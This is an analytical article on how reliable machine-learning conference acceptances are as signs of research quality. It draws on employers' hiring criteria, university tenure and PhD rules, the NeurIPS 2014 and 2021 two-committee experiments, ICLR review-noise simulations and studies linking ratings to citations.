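In July 2023 the chipmaker NVIDIA advertised a research job for people with at least eight papers at prominent conferences such as ICML. Academics protested. According to The Hindu, the company apologised, called the requirement an "error" and said it did not want to sacrifice quality for quantity. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the newspaper that the requirement was "obviously silly, especially for a non-academic job".

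In a more recent vacancy, *Research Scientist, 3D Computer Vision*, NVIDIA no longer specifies a number of papers, but applicants still need an outstanding publication record and must have "regularly published at top venues", which the company lists by name.

Google requires much less. The minimum for its *Research Scientist, Paradigms of Intelligence* (2026), advertised in July, is a doctorate or equivalent experience and one scientific submission, which may be to a public repository with no peer review. Google prefers but does not require first-author or last-author papers at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, though this preference may decide who gets an interview when many people apply. Requirements at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, vary by job. For *Research Scientist, Information Quality*, which closed to applicants in April 2026, DeepMind wanted a strong record at top conferences or journals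 and named six conferences as examples. For *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, it wanted peer-reviewed publications but named no venue.

Adverts don't reveal how recruiters choose, and few insiders have described it. Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, wrote an account in 2021 and published it five years later in *Throwback Thursday* (Raffel, 2026). He recalls that in his first year on the graduate admissions committee at the University of North Carolina, many applicants for master's and doctoral places already had several papers at top venues. He was tempted to choose them because they might start publishing soon after they arrived. At Google Brain, an AI laboratory where he had worked before, the leaders emailed everyone after each set of conference decisions to congratulate them on the number of papers accepted. Raffel thinks all this gives researchers bad incentives.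 He pays little attention to whether a paper has been published, and he has hired students with no first-author papers.

Some universities specify a number of papers in their promotion and tenure criteria. University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) requires 15 refereed papers, at least three of them "significant", for a computer scientist's research to be rated excellent. A paper can count as significant because of its venue, for example one with an h-index of at least 20 (roughly, 20 recent papers with at least 20 citations each), or because other people have cited it 30 times. Each significant paper after the third counts double, so nine significant papers are enough. The candidate also needs grants and good letters from outside reviewers, and the committee can make allowances.

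Other departments don't rely on paper counts. American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) puts conference papers alongside journal articles without setting a number or naming a venue. Boston University's *CS Department Faculty Expectations* (2022) treats the publication record as an important sign of quality but requires reviewers to weigh it together with citations and expert opinion.

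Doctoral students often face stricter rules than professors do. Washington State University's *Publication Policy* requires the students it covers to have two papers in listed top-tier conferences or journals by the time they defend their theses. Florida State University's *Minimum Satisfactory Progress of a PhD Student in the FSU CS Department* requires one paper as the main author at a venue that CORE grades B or better. Students can meet Lanzhou University's *Graduation Requirements* in several ways, including one paper at a venue in class A of the China Computer Federation's list or three in class B. Under such rules, an acceptance can decide whether a student gets a degree, a far bigger effect than a few points' difference in the chance of a job at Google. Not every university has such a rule. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, has abolished its requirement that doctoral students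 publish at a listed journal or conference.

### Why a careful employer may still use a noisy sign

Raffel advises reading people's papers and judging for yourself. This is practical for a professor choosing two students but may not be for a company with hundreds of applicants.

Suppose that 500 people apply to a company for a research job and 100 of them are strong researchers. Half of the strong ones have a paper at a selective conference, and so do a fifth of the other 400. That makes 130 applicants with a paper, of whom 50 are strong (38%), and 370 without one, of whom 50 are strong (14%). Reading an applicant's work properly takes three hours, so reading everyone's would take 1,500. The company decides to spend 150 hours reading the work of 50 people. It can expect to find 10 strong researchers if it picks the 50 at random from all applicants, and 19 if it picks them at random from those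 with a paper.

Half of the strong applicants have no accepted paper, and most applicants who have one aren't strong. Looking for a paper still nearly doubles the number of strong applicants the company finds in the same amount of time. These numbers are invented, but looking for a paper helps whenever strong researchers are more likely than others to have one.

Economists call this kind of sign a *signal*. In the standard account, published by Michael Spence in 1973, a signal works because it is harder for weaker candidates to get. If a strong researcher's submissions are accepted half the time and a weaker one's a fifth of the time, the strong researcher needs two attempts on average to get a paper accepted and the weaker one needs five. Language models have already made writing a paper much less work. If attempts came to take little effort, the signal would lose value, because an acceptance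 would mostly show that somebody had submitted often.

The argument supports using acceptances to decide whose work to read first, but not counting them instead of reading, because most of the 130 applicants with a paper are not the people the company wants. It also doesn't explain why employers should care about the decision when they can see the reviews. Anyone can look up the ratings of a rejected ICLR paper for free, and a paper that just missed with a 7, a 6 and a 6 is nearly as good a sign as one that just got in. Still, the companies in the study seem to have treated the two authors differently.

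If every company uses the same sign, they all compete for the same 50 strong applicants and overlook the other 50. An employer that read some of the remaining 370 applications would find fewer strong researchers per hour but face less competition for them.

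## Would a different set of reviewers accept the same papers?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees separately judge the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These experiments are still the most direct evidence of how reliable an acceptance is.

### The two experiments

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee took the papers from first reviews to decision, and authors replied to each committee separately. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. Cortes had guessed that the committees would disagree about 25% of the papers, and Lawrence had guessed 20%. The committees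 disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues copied a tenth of the submissions, gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, and made sure no senior area chair handled both copies. Only the authors knew which papers were duplicates, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

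| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Overlap between committees | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The 580 papers in the last column include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Counting them as agreement is generous, since nobody knows what the committees would have decided. Huang (2026) left them out in *The Review Lottery* and got a disagreement rate of 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 figure.

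### Why a quarter and a half describe the same result

Disagreement about 23% of papers sounds tolerable until one works out what a lottery would produce. Suppose each committee ignores the papers and accepts each one with probability p. The first accepts and the second rejects with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average:

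2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

A lottery would therefore produce disagreement about 35.1% of the papers. The real committees cut that by about a third.

The committees agreed so often mainly because both rejected most papers. An employer looks only at acceptances, where the agreement is much weaker. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. The 99 papers that both accepted account for 198 of these, and the other 203 are papers that only one committee accepted. So about half of the accepted list (50.6%) would have changed with a different committee. The overlap is 1 − d/(2p), where d is the disagreement rate and p is the acceptance rate, or 49.4% here. Random selection at the same acceptance rate would give an overlap of 22.7%, about half as much.

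Rejections were more stable than acceptances. A paper that one 2021 committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, although this is partly because committees reject most papers.

The 2014 overlap comes from fewer than 90 acceptances, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) estimates that the true value could lie anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. Huang's 95% range for 2021 is 43% to 55%. The experiments show no sign that review became less consistent as the conference grew, but they could easily have missed a modest change.

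Some authors in 2021 also put more effort into the copy that seemed more likely to be accepted. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher ratings. This could have made the committees disagree more often, but NeurIPS accepted only two of those papers, so the effect on the main result is probably small.

Afterwards, the chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because only one committee noticed a problem, such as an incorrect proof or an earlier paper with a similar result. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

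### Talks and spotlights

Researchers list talks (oral presentations) and spotlights on their CVs as honours. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or spotlights, and the other chose 25. The committees agreed on three papers, compared with about one expected if they had chosen at random.

The other committee accepted spotlight papers no more often than posters. It rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights (54%) and 177 of the 347 posters (51%). It accepted all six papers chosen for talks, but only as posters, and six are too few to show much.

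Part of the reason is that picking the best 3% of papers means choosing among many good ones, and reviewers still disagree about good papers. Greater selectivity also reduces the overlap at higher acceptance rates. If the committees had also rejected the posters that area chairs marked as possible rejections, the acceptance rate would have fallen to 16.0% and the overlap to about 37%. If they had instead accepted the rejected papers marked as possible acceptances, the rate would have risen to 34.4% and the overlap to about 57%, which is no better compared with a lottery than the actual result. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective NeurIPS would probably be more arbitrary.

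The chairs also consider how broadly interesting a paper is, not only its ratings. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, compared the chairs' choices with simply taking the papers with the highest average ratings. That rule would have given an overlap of about 25%, compared with about 11% for the chairs' choices. Chairs can have good reasons to choose differently, such as wanting a varied programme. But an employer who treats a spotlight as much stronger evidence than a poster is relying on the least repeatable part of the process.

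### How much of a rating do reviewers share?

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 ratings from the 2014 conference. They treated the rating that reviewer j gives paper i as a sum of three parts:

rating = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the reviewers' shared opinion of the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is to papers in general, and e is the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. Their variances, which measure how much each contributes to the differences between ratings, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. A conference can estimate a reviewer's generosity from their other ratings and subtract it. Shared and individual opinion then each account for about half of the remaining variance.

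They then simulated a conference with ratings of this kind, three reviewers per paper and a 23% acceptance rate. The overlap was a little over 60%, higher than the 50% in the experiment but within the experiment's margin of error.

The half is probably too optimistic. If two reviewers' ratings of a paper correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

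With r = 0.5 and three reviewers, R is 0.75. But the two committees' average ratings in 2014 correlated at only 0.55, which implies that r was about 0.29. The gap probably arises because reviewers of the same paper read one another's comments and converge on opinions that a separate committee would not share. In 2021, weeks of discussion raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586.

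*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar figure for a much larger group of conferences. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025, independent reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If ratings follow a normal distribution, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers.

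Better reviewing might raise these numbers, but there is probably a limit, because even people who know the papers well disagree about how to rank them. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

Reliable decisions can still lack validity. Cortes and Lawrence gave the example of two committees that accept papers by counting their references. If committees are going to make mistakes, some inconsistency may even help, because a paper of an unfashionable kind can succeed on the second try, whereas perfectly consistent committees would reject it everywhere. The shared part of a rating can include shared fashions and prejudices. (Whether ratings predict how often other researchers cite a paper is a separate question.)

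### Has an acceptance become less reliable since 2023?

ICLR has never run a two-committee experiment, but it publishes its reviews. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used reviewers' initial ratings, given before authors reply, to estimate what such an experiment would find for ICLR 2023 through ICLR 2027. Authors submitted their ICLR 2027 papers in 2026.

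Their model gives each paper a quality, defined as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common. Each rating is that quality plus a random error, rounded to the nearest grade on the form. The researchers estimated the size of this error for each year from how closely ratings of the same paper matched. They then simulated a conference with that year's error, grading scale and number of reviews per paper. The simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings and broke ties at random. They ran the simulation again with new reviewers and measured the overlap between the two sets of accepted papers.

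| ICLR | Reviews per paper | Grades on the scale | Correlation between two reviews (model) | Overlap (simulated) | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.75 | 6 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 3.86 | 6 | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 4.05 | 6 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 3.90 | 6 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 3.09 | 4 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

A top-tenth paper is one that would rank in the top tenth if very many independent reviewers read it. In the simulation, the risk of rejecting such a paper doubled in four years, while the number of papers grew eightfold.

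The variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 in 2023 to 2.05 in 2025, so reviewers did not become more erratic over that period. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, became rarer, and by 2025 six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, the grades on either side of the acceptance threshold. With papers rated so similarly, an ordinary difference of opinion is enough to move one across the threshold. Perhaps more of the new submissions were middling, or perhaps reviewers became reluctant to give an 8, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

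About half of the total fall in overlap came in the last year, and most of that was due to how ICLR collected its ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2026 conference and then made the 2027 changes one at a time. The larger review error lowered the overlap by 0.8 points. Fewer reviews per paper lowered it by 2.6 to 3.3 points and the coarser scale by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on which change came first. Fewer reviews and the coarser scale also account for slightly more than half of the rise in the rejection risk for top-tenth papers since 2023.

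The 2027 figures are also provisional, because the ratings come from a snapshot on November 6, 2026, early in the discussion period, and more reviews may have arrived since. However, ICLR asked for only three completed reviews per paper in its guide for area chairs, so the final number of reviews may not be much higher.

The simulation probably also exaggerates the harm done by the coarser scale. With three reviews on a four-grade scale, 21% of the simulated papers have an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff (two 2s and a 3, for example), and the simulation chooses among them at random. Real area chairs would read the reviews, and though they might not choose very consistently, they should do better than chance.

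The larger problem is that ICLR makes its decisions after reply and discussion, not on first-round ratings. In 2025, about a quarter of the papers that led on first-round ratings were not accepted. Huang instead estimated review noise from the final ratings of 36,113 papers from ICLR 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend. By that estimate, a new set of reviewers would change the decision on 20% to 25% of papers each year. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend when they applied their own model to the final ratings.

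The final ratings make reviewers look more reliable than they are, though. Between the first round and the last in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33, not counting withdrawn papers. Nearly all the changes were upward. Reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the others on the same paper, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above. Some reviewers had surely learned something from the authors' replies, and others may have just given in. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion hardly increased the agreement between separate committees, so agreement within one committee is weak evidence that another would decide the same way. Huang's estimator also underestimated disagreement when tested against that experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement about 21.9% of papers, when the true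 figure was 26.6%.

Many researchers blame inconsistent decisions on careless reviews. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviews have got worse. They sampled up to 1,000 reviews from each year of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology. They scored each review on six measures, including its length, how many requests it made, how specific its suggestions were, and how often it referred to particular parts of the paper. The combined score agreed moderately to strongly with human raters' judgement. Neither the median review nor the worst tenth showed a consistent decline.

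This fits the finding that reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether acceptances have become less reliable. Two long, specific and courteous reviews can recommend opposite decisions. Longer, more detailed reviews also score higher on the measures, and a language model can supply length and detail without understanding the paper. Most of the NeurIPS and ACL reviews in the sample concern accepted papers, because those conferences don't publish the rest by default. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that people might perceive a decline even if there isn't one, because more people receive bad reviews as the number of reviews grows, even if the share of bad ones stays the same.

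The first reading of a paper at ICLR probably reveals less about it than it did in 2023. No one knows whether the final decision is also less repeatable, and only an experiment in which two committees review the same papers could show that.

### What this does to a researcher's record

Cortes and Lawrence advised being very wary of counting papers at top conferences to judge a researcher. They worried most about people early in their careers and about company performance reviews, which may cover only a short period. In both cases the count depends on a few decisions.

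Suppose that two researchers each submit eight papers. Each of the first researcher's papers has a 35% chance of acceptance and each of the second's has a 25% chance, and the decisions are independent. The stronger researcher can expect 2.8 acceptances and the weaker one 2.0. The probability of getting exactly k acceptances from n submissions is

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The weaker researcher has a 43% chance of getting at least as many papers accepted as the stronger one. The weaker researcher has more in nearly a quarter of comparisons, and the two tie in about a fifth. The 43% comes from multiplying, for each possible number of acceptances, the probability that the weaker researcher gets exactly that many by the probability that the stronger one gets that many or fewer, then adding up the results.

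Longer records help, but slowly:

| Submissions each | Average lead of the stronger researcher | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the weaker one matches or beats the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 33% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 23% |
| 64 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 13% |

Doubling the number of submissions doubles the average lead but increases the effect of luck, measured by the standard deviation, by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of 2. In areas where a doctorate yields two or three papers, a new graduate is near the top of the table. A professor with a long record may be near the bottom, where one comparison in eight is still wrong.

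A count works better when the difference is large. If the stronger researcher's papers had a 50% chance instead of 35%, the weaker one would have at least as many acceptances 21% of the time after eight submissions each. So a short record can separate an outstanding researcher from an average one fairly well, but it is poor at ranking the applicants on a shortlist, who are usually all good.

Some of this error would remain even if the committee judged every paper perfectly, because everyone writes some papers that are better than others and eight papers are a small sample of a person's work. The model in Arbuzov and colleagues' earlier paper, fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from reviewers. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between an author's ability and the quality of their papers. Under this model, a perfect committee that accepted the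 best quarter of papers would accept 22% of an average author's papers and 42% of those by an author one standard deviation higher in ability, who is ahead of about 84% of authors. With three reviews as noisy as those at NeurIPS, the figures become 23% and 37%. After eight submissions each, the average author would have at least as many papers accepted as the better one about 27% of the time with perfect committees and 37% with noisy reviews. Noisy reviewing adds noticeably to the error, but most of the error would remain without it.

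Arbuzov and colleagues also used this model to measure how much a past acceptance reveals about a researcher's ability. After three simulated years, authors with an acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues attributed this small gap to noise in the review process. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because if a single author's ability determined each paper's quality, authors with one acceptance would average nearly half a standard deviation above the mean, even with noisy reviews. Much of the weakening probably comes from co-authors, who share the credit whatever their ability, and from prolific authors, who get more chances at acceptance.

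The table also overstates the reliability of long records, because real submissions are not independent. Researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so 16 submissions may represent only ten pieces of work. And if reviewers throughout a field dislike some kind of research, the people who do it will face that dislike every time, and a longer record will make it seem more certain that they are weak.

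## Are accepted papers better than rejected ones?

Accepted papers are better on average than rejected ones, but by less than the prestige of a selective conference suggests, and acceptance itself may account for some of the measured gap. The two-committee experiments measure only whether committees agree. Testing whether a committee chose well requires comparing its decisions with something outside the review, such as later citations, and every such comparison has problems.

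### Agreement can rise while decisions get worse

In a model of ICLR by Arbuzov and colleagues, reviews became more consistent while acceptance decisions became less accurate. The model counts a paper as belonging on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by the standard its reviewers share. The researchers simulated the rating changes that followed authors' replies in 2025, without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies do contain information, so real discussions may well do better.

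Accepted papers are clearly better by the reviewers' shared standard. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, which used first-round ratings, the median accepted paper ranked above 75% of submissions and the median rejected paper above 38%. But 41% of the accepted papers did not merit acceptance by that standard, and 22% came from the bottom half of submissions.

Decisions about the best and worst papers also seem to reflect something in the papers themselves. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict acceptance from the paper alone, with the authors' identities removed. The models did best on papers with very high or very low ratings and poorly on those in between.

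All of this would still be true if reviewers shared a taste for something worthless, so the outside evidence matters more.

### Citations

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers from NeurIPS 2014 seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average rating and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They used the logarithm of citations because a few papers get thousands and most get few. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues. Among these the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

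Larger and more recent samples give similar results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with citations per month for accepted papers with at least one citation. The correlation was 0.15 for 4,920 papers from ICLR 2018 to 2023, and between 0.09 and 0.10 for each year of NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. With a correlation of 0.15, the higher-rated of two accepted papers gets more citations about 55% of the time.

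In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. They sorted the 1,000 most cited into ten groups of 100 by citation count. The top group averaged 214 citations and a rating of 5.32, while the bottom group averaged six citations and a rating of 5.06. They also reported a correlation of 0.49 between ratings and citations for the same 1,000 papers, which is hard to reconcile with such similar average ratings, so this study is weak evidence.

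### Restriction of range

The main reply to the low correlations is that most of them come from accepted papers, nearly all of which have high ratings. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Similarly, university entrance exam scores may predict grades poorly among admitted students, partly because the university turned away the low scorers who might have struggled.

If ratings and quality correlate at r across all submissions, the correlation among accepted papers is

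r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of ratings among accepted papers divided by the standard deviation among all submissions. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, u is 0.49. A correlation of 0.50 across all submissions then becomes

0.50 × 0.49 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.24) = 0.27

So reviewers could be fairly good judges and still look mediocre to anyone who studies only accepted papers.

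The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the correlation across all submissions from the correlation in one group. For the rejected three quarters, u is 0.73. The table adds ICLR figures from *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Papers | Correlation in this group | Implied correlation across all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 | 0.10 |
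| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Tran and colleagues | ICLR, posters | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Tran and colleagues | ICLR, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.09 to 0.10 | about 0.2 |

Most of the estimates in the last column are between 0.2 and 0.33. They are rough and probably a little high, because area chairs don't accept papers strictly by rating, so the accepted papers vary more than the formula assumes. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate of 0.05 is lower, but its standard error is also 0.05, so the true figure could easily be 0.15.

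This weakens their conclusion that reviewers spot bad papers better than good ones. An overall correlation of 0.3 would produce about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones, even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. The difference they found is somewhat larger than that, but the excess could be due to chance.

The reply doesn't show that ratings predict citations well. If the overall correlation were 0.50, the correlation among accepted papers should be about 0.27, and none of these studies found one close to that. With an overall correlation of 0.3, a randomly chosen accepted paper would have more citations than a randomly chosen rejected one about 64% of the time.

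The correlation is weak partly because the ratings are noisy. Ratings from the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 correlated at 0.55, so the opinion that reviewers share should correlate with citations at about 0.3 / √0.55, or 0.40. More reviewers would bring a conference closer to that figure but not beyond it.

The overall correlation applies when an employer compares an applicant with an accepted paper to one with a rejected paper. If both applicants have accepted papers, the correlation among accepted papers applies instead, and a difference in the papers' ratings is a very weak predictor of which one other researchers will use.

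### Do conferences find the cited papers or create them?

Citations are only a proxy for quality. A paper on a popular topic has more potential citers than an equally good paper on an obscure one. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and ratings grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

Acceptance may also raise citations directly, because more people see the paper and trust it. Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between ratings and citation rates across all ICLR submissions, but much lower correlations within the accepted and rejected groups. They attributed most of the overall relationship to the exposure accepted papers get at the conference.

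Restriction of range accounts for part of that drop. By itself, it would reduce 0.46 to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. The 0.17 among posters isn't surprising, since posters exclude talks and spotlights and so cover an even narrower range. But the 0.22 among rejected papers is well below 0.35, so something other than the rating must separate accepted papers from rejected ones. The obvious candidate is exposure, but area chairs may also notice merits that the ratings miss.

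Comparisons between whole conferences are ambiguous in the same way. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found a strong correlation between a conference's acceptance rate and its median citations. Selective conferences may choose better papers, but authors may also send work they expect to be minor to easier conferences, and a prestigious conference can make a paper more visible and credible. To separate these effects, a conference would have to accept some papers at random.

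Exposure makes accepted papers look better than they are, but resubmission also improves how rejected papers look. Of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 33 at ICML, 13 at ICLR and 15 at a later NeurIPS. The comparison counts these papers as rejected, although they had the publicity of a leading conference and their authors had more time to improve them. Tran and colleagues found that papers online for more than three months before ICLR's deadline, many of them probably rejected elsewhere, did better than new ones.

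### Papers that change direction

A paper can attract many citations by making a small improvement to a popular method. Researchers who study science also try to measure whether a paper is *disruptive*, meaning that the work following it goes in a different direction from the work the paper builds on.

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) calculated a disruptiveness score for ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. An algorithm gives each paper two lists of numbers, one for its place among the papers that led to it and one for its place among the papers that followed. The more the two lists differ, the higher the score. The average was 0.760 for 8,586 accepted papers and 0.762 for 13,716 rejected ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The correlation between ratings and disruptiveness was −0.003. Rejected papers were slightly more likely to score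 in the top tenth (10.3% compared with 9.5%).

This comparison has gaps. It counts only citations between ICLR submissions. About 71% of the 24,900 rejected papers never reappeared on a preprint server or at another indexed venue, so the rejected papers in the comparison are mostly those whose authors persisted. Huang also reports the same percentages and test result for the 7,167 rejected papers that did reappear, so it is unclear which group they describe.

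A low score isn't a sign of a bad paper, either. One ICLR best paper, on the mathematics behind image generators, scored at only the 26th percentile. Huang cautiously suggests that reviewers choose papers for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, which have little to do with changing the direction of a field. That seems right, and it makes the result a poor argument that review has failed, but a better one against assuming that someone with many accepted papers has original ideas.

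Huang's citation data are consistent with those of the other studies. Rejected papers that came close to acceptance had a median of about nine citations from outside ICLR, compared with about five for clear rejections.

Huang also found that reviewers gave higher ratings to papers on some fashionable topics, such as text-to-video generation, than their later disruptiveness would justify. Papers on quantum machine learning and active learning got lower ratings than their disruptiveness would justify. This could be a bias towards fashion, or it could be because it is harder for any one paper to redirect a crowded field.

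### What authors think of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Asking them to rank their own submissions avoids part of this problem, since they can't put every paper first. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) uses such rankings from ICML 2023, where 1,342 researchers who had submitted several papers ranked 2,592 papers. Its citation analysis covers 797 of these researchers and the 16 months from July 2023.

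Papers their authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The pattern held among accepted papers (27.4 and 13.8) and among rejected ones (12.4 and 6.4). Accepted papers also averaged about twice as many citations as rejected papers with the same position in their authors' rankings. ICML rejected 7 of the 22 papers that gained more than 150 citations, and four of those seven were their authors' top-ranked papers.

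Su and colleagues concluded that authors' rankings predict citations better than reviewers' ratings do. The evidence for accepted papers is thinner than it looks.

| Average citations | Authors' top paper | Authors' bottom paper | Highest-rated paper | Lowest-rated paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The averages for accepted papers come from 280 authors, and one paper had 979 citations, which adds at least 3.5 to the average of any group that includes it. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers rated it below the authors' other papers. Subtracting 3.5 from the averages that include it leaves about 24 and 14 for the authors' rankings, and about 26 and 14 for the reviewers' ratings. So for accepted papers, the advantage of the rankings depends on that one paper. For rejected papers, the authors' rankings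 separated the more cited from the less cited while the ratings barely did, and no single paper explains that result.

The typical difference is also much smaller than a factor of two. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author ranked it first and 6 if its author ranked it last, so most of the doubling comes from a few highly cited papers.

Authors might cause the difference by promoting their favourite papers. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding self-citations, and authors had posted their top and bottom papers online at nearly the same time. Su and colleagues also argued that publicity at the conference could not explain a gap that existed within two months of its opening. That argument is only partly convincing, because more than half of the papers were online before the reviews came out, and authors could have been promoting them for months.

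Authors are much worse at predicting a committee's decisions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed NeurIPS 2021 authors just after the submission deadline. The survey form listed the conference's recent acceptance rate, about 21%. The authors' median estimate of their own chances was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Estimates up to 35% were quite accurate, but above that a higher estimate did not mean a higher chance of acceptance. The authors' rankings of their own papers disagreed with the committee's decisions about a third of the time.

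### Papers that last

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, gives Test-of-Time awards to papers from 10 and 25 years earlier that had a major impact. The computational linguist Ehud Reiter noted in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* that none of the winners had won a Best Paper award when they were published. A master's student had presented one of the 2026 winners at a student workshop, outside the main conference.

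Best Paper awards are so rare that this could happen even if the committees had good judgement. Suppose that one paper in 200 wins Best Paper, and that winners are 20 times as likely as other papers to have lasting influence. Only about 9% of Test-of-Time papers would be former Best Papers, and a list of 20 would include none about 15% of the time. The comparison also leaves out rejected papers, since both awards go to papers that ACL published. Still, it suggests that an employer shouldn't treat a Best Paper award as a forecast of lasting influence, and the student's paper shows that important work can start at the edge of a conference.

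### Prestige and gender

Acceptance could also depend on who wrote the paper. *Causal inference with textual data*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, cites an earlier study of 5,027 submissions, which found that ratings of the most prestigious authors' papers fell significantly after ICLR stopped showing reviewers the authors' names.

Area chairs may have favoured famous universities even among papers with the same ratings. Tran and colleagues predicted acceptance at ICLR 2020 from a paper's average rating and whether it came from one of the ten highest-ranked universities. In their model, a paper from one of the ten had the same chance of acceptance as a paper from elsewhere rated 0.15 points higher. That difference raises an even chance of acceptance to about 59%, but hardly matters for a paper with very high or very low ratings. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of the effect.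 Papers from Google had no advantage, and papers from Microsoft had a disadvantage equivalent to half a rating point, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on prestige.

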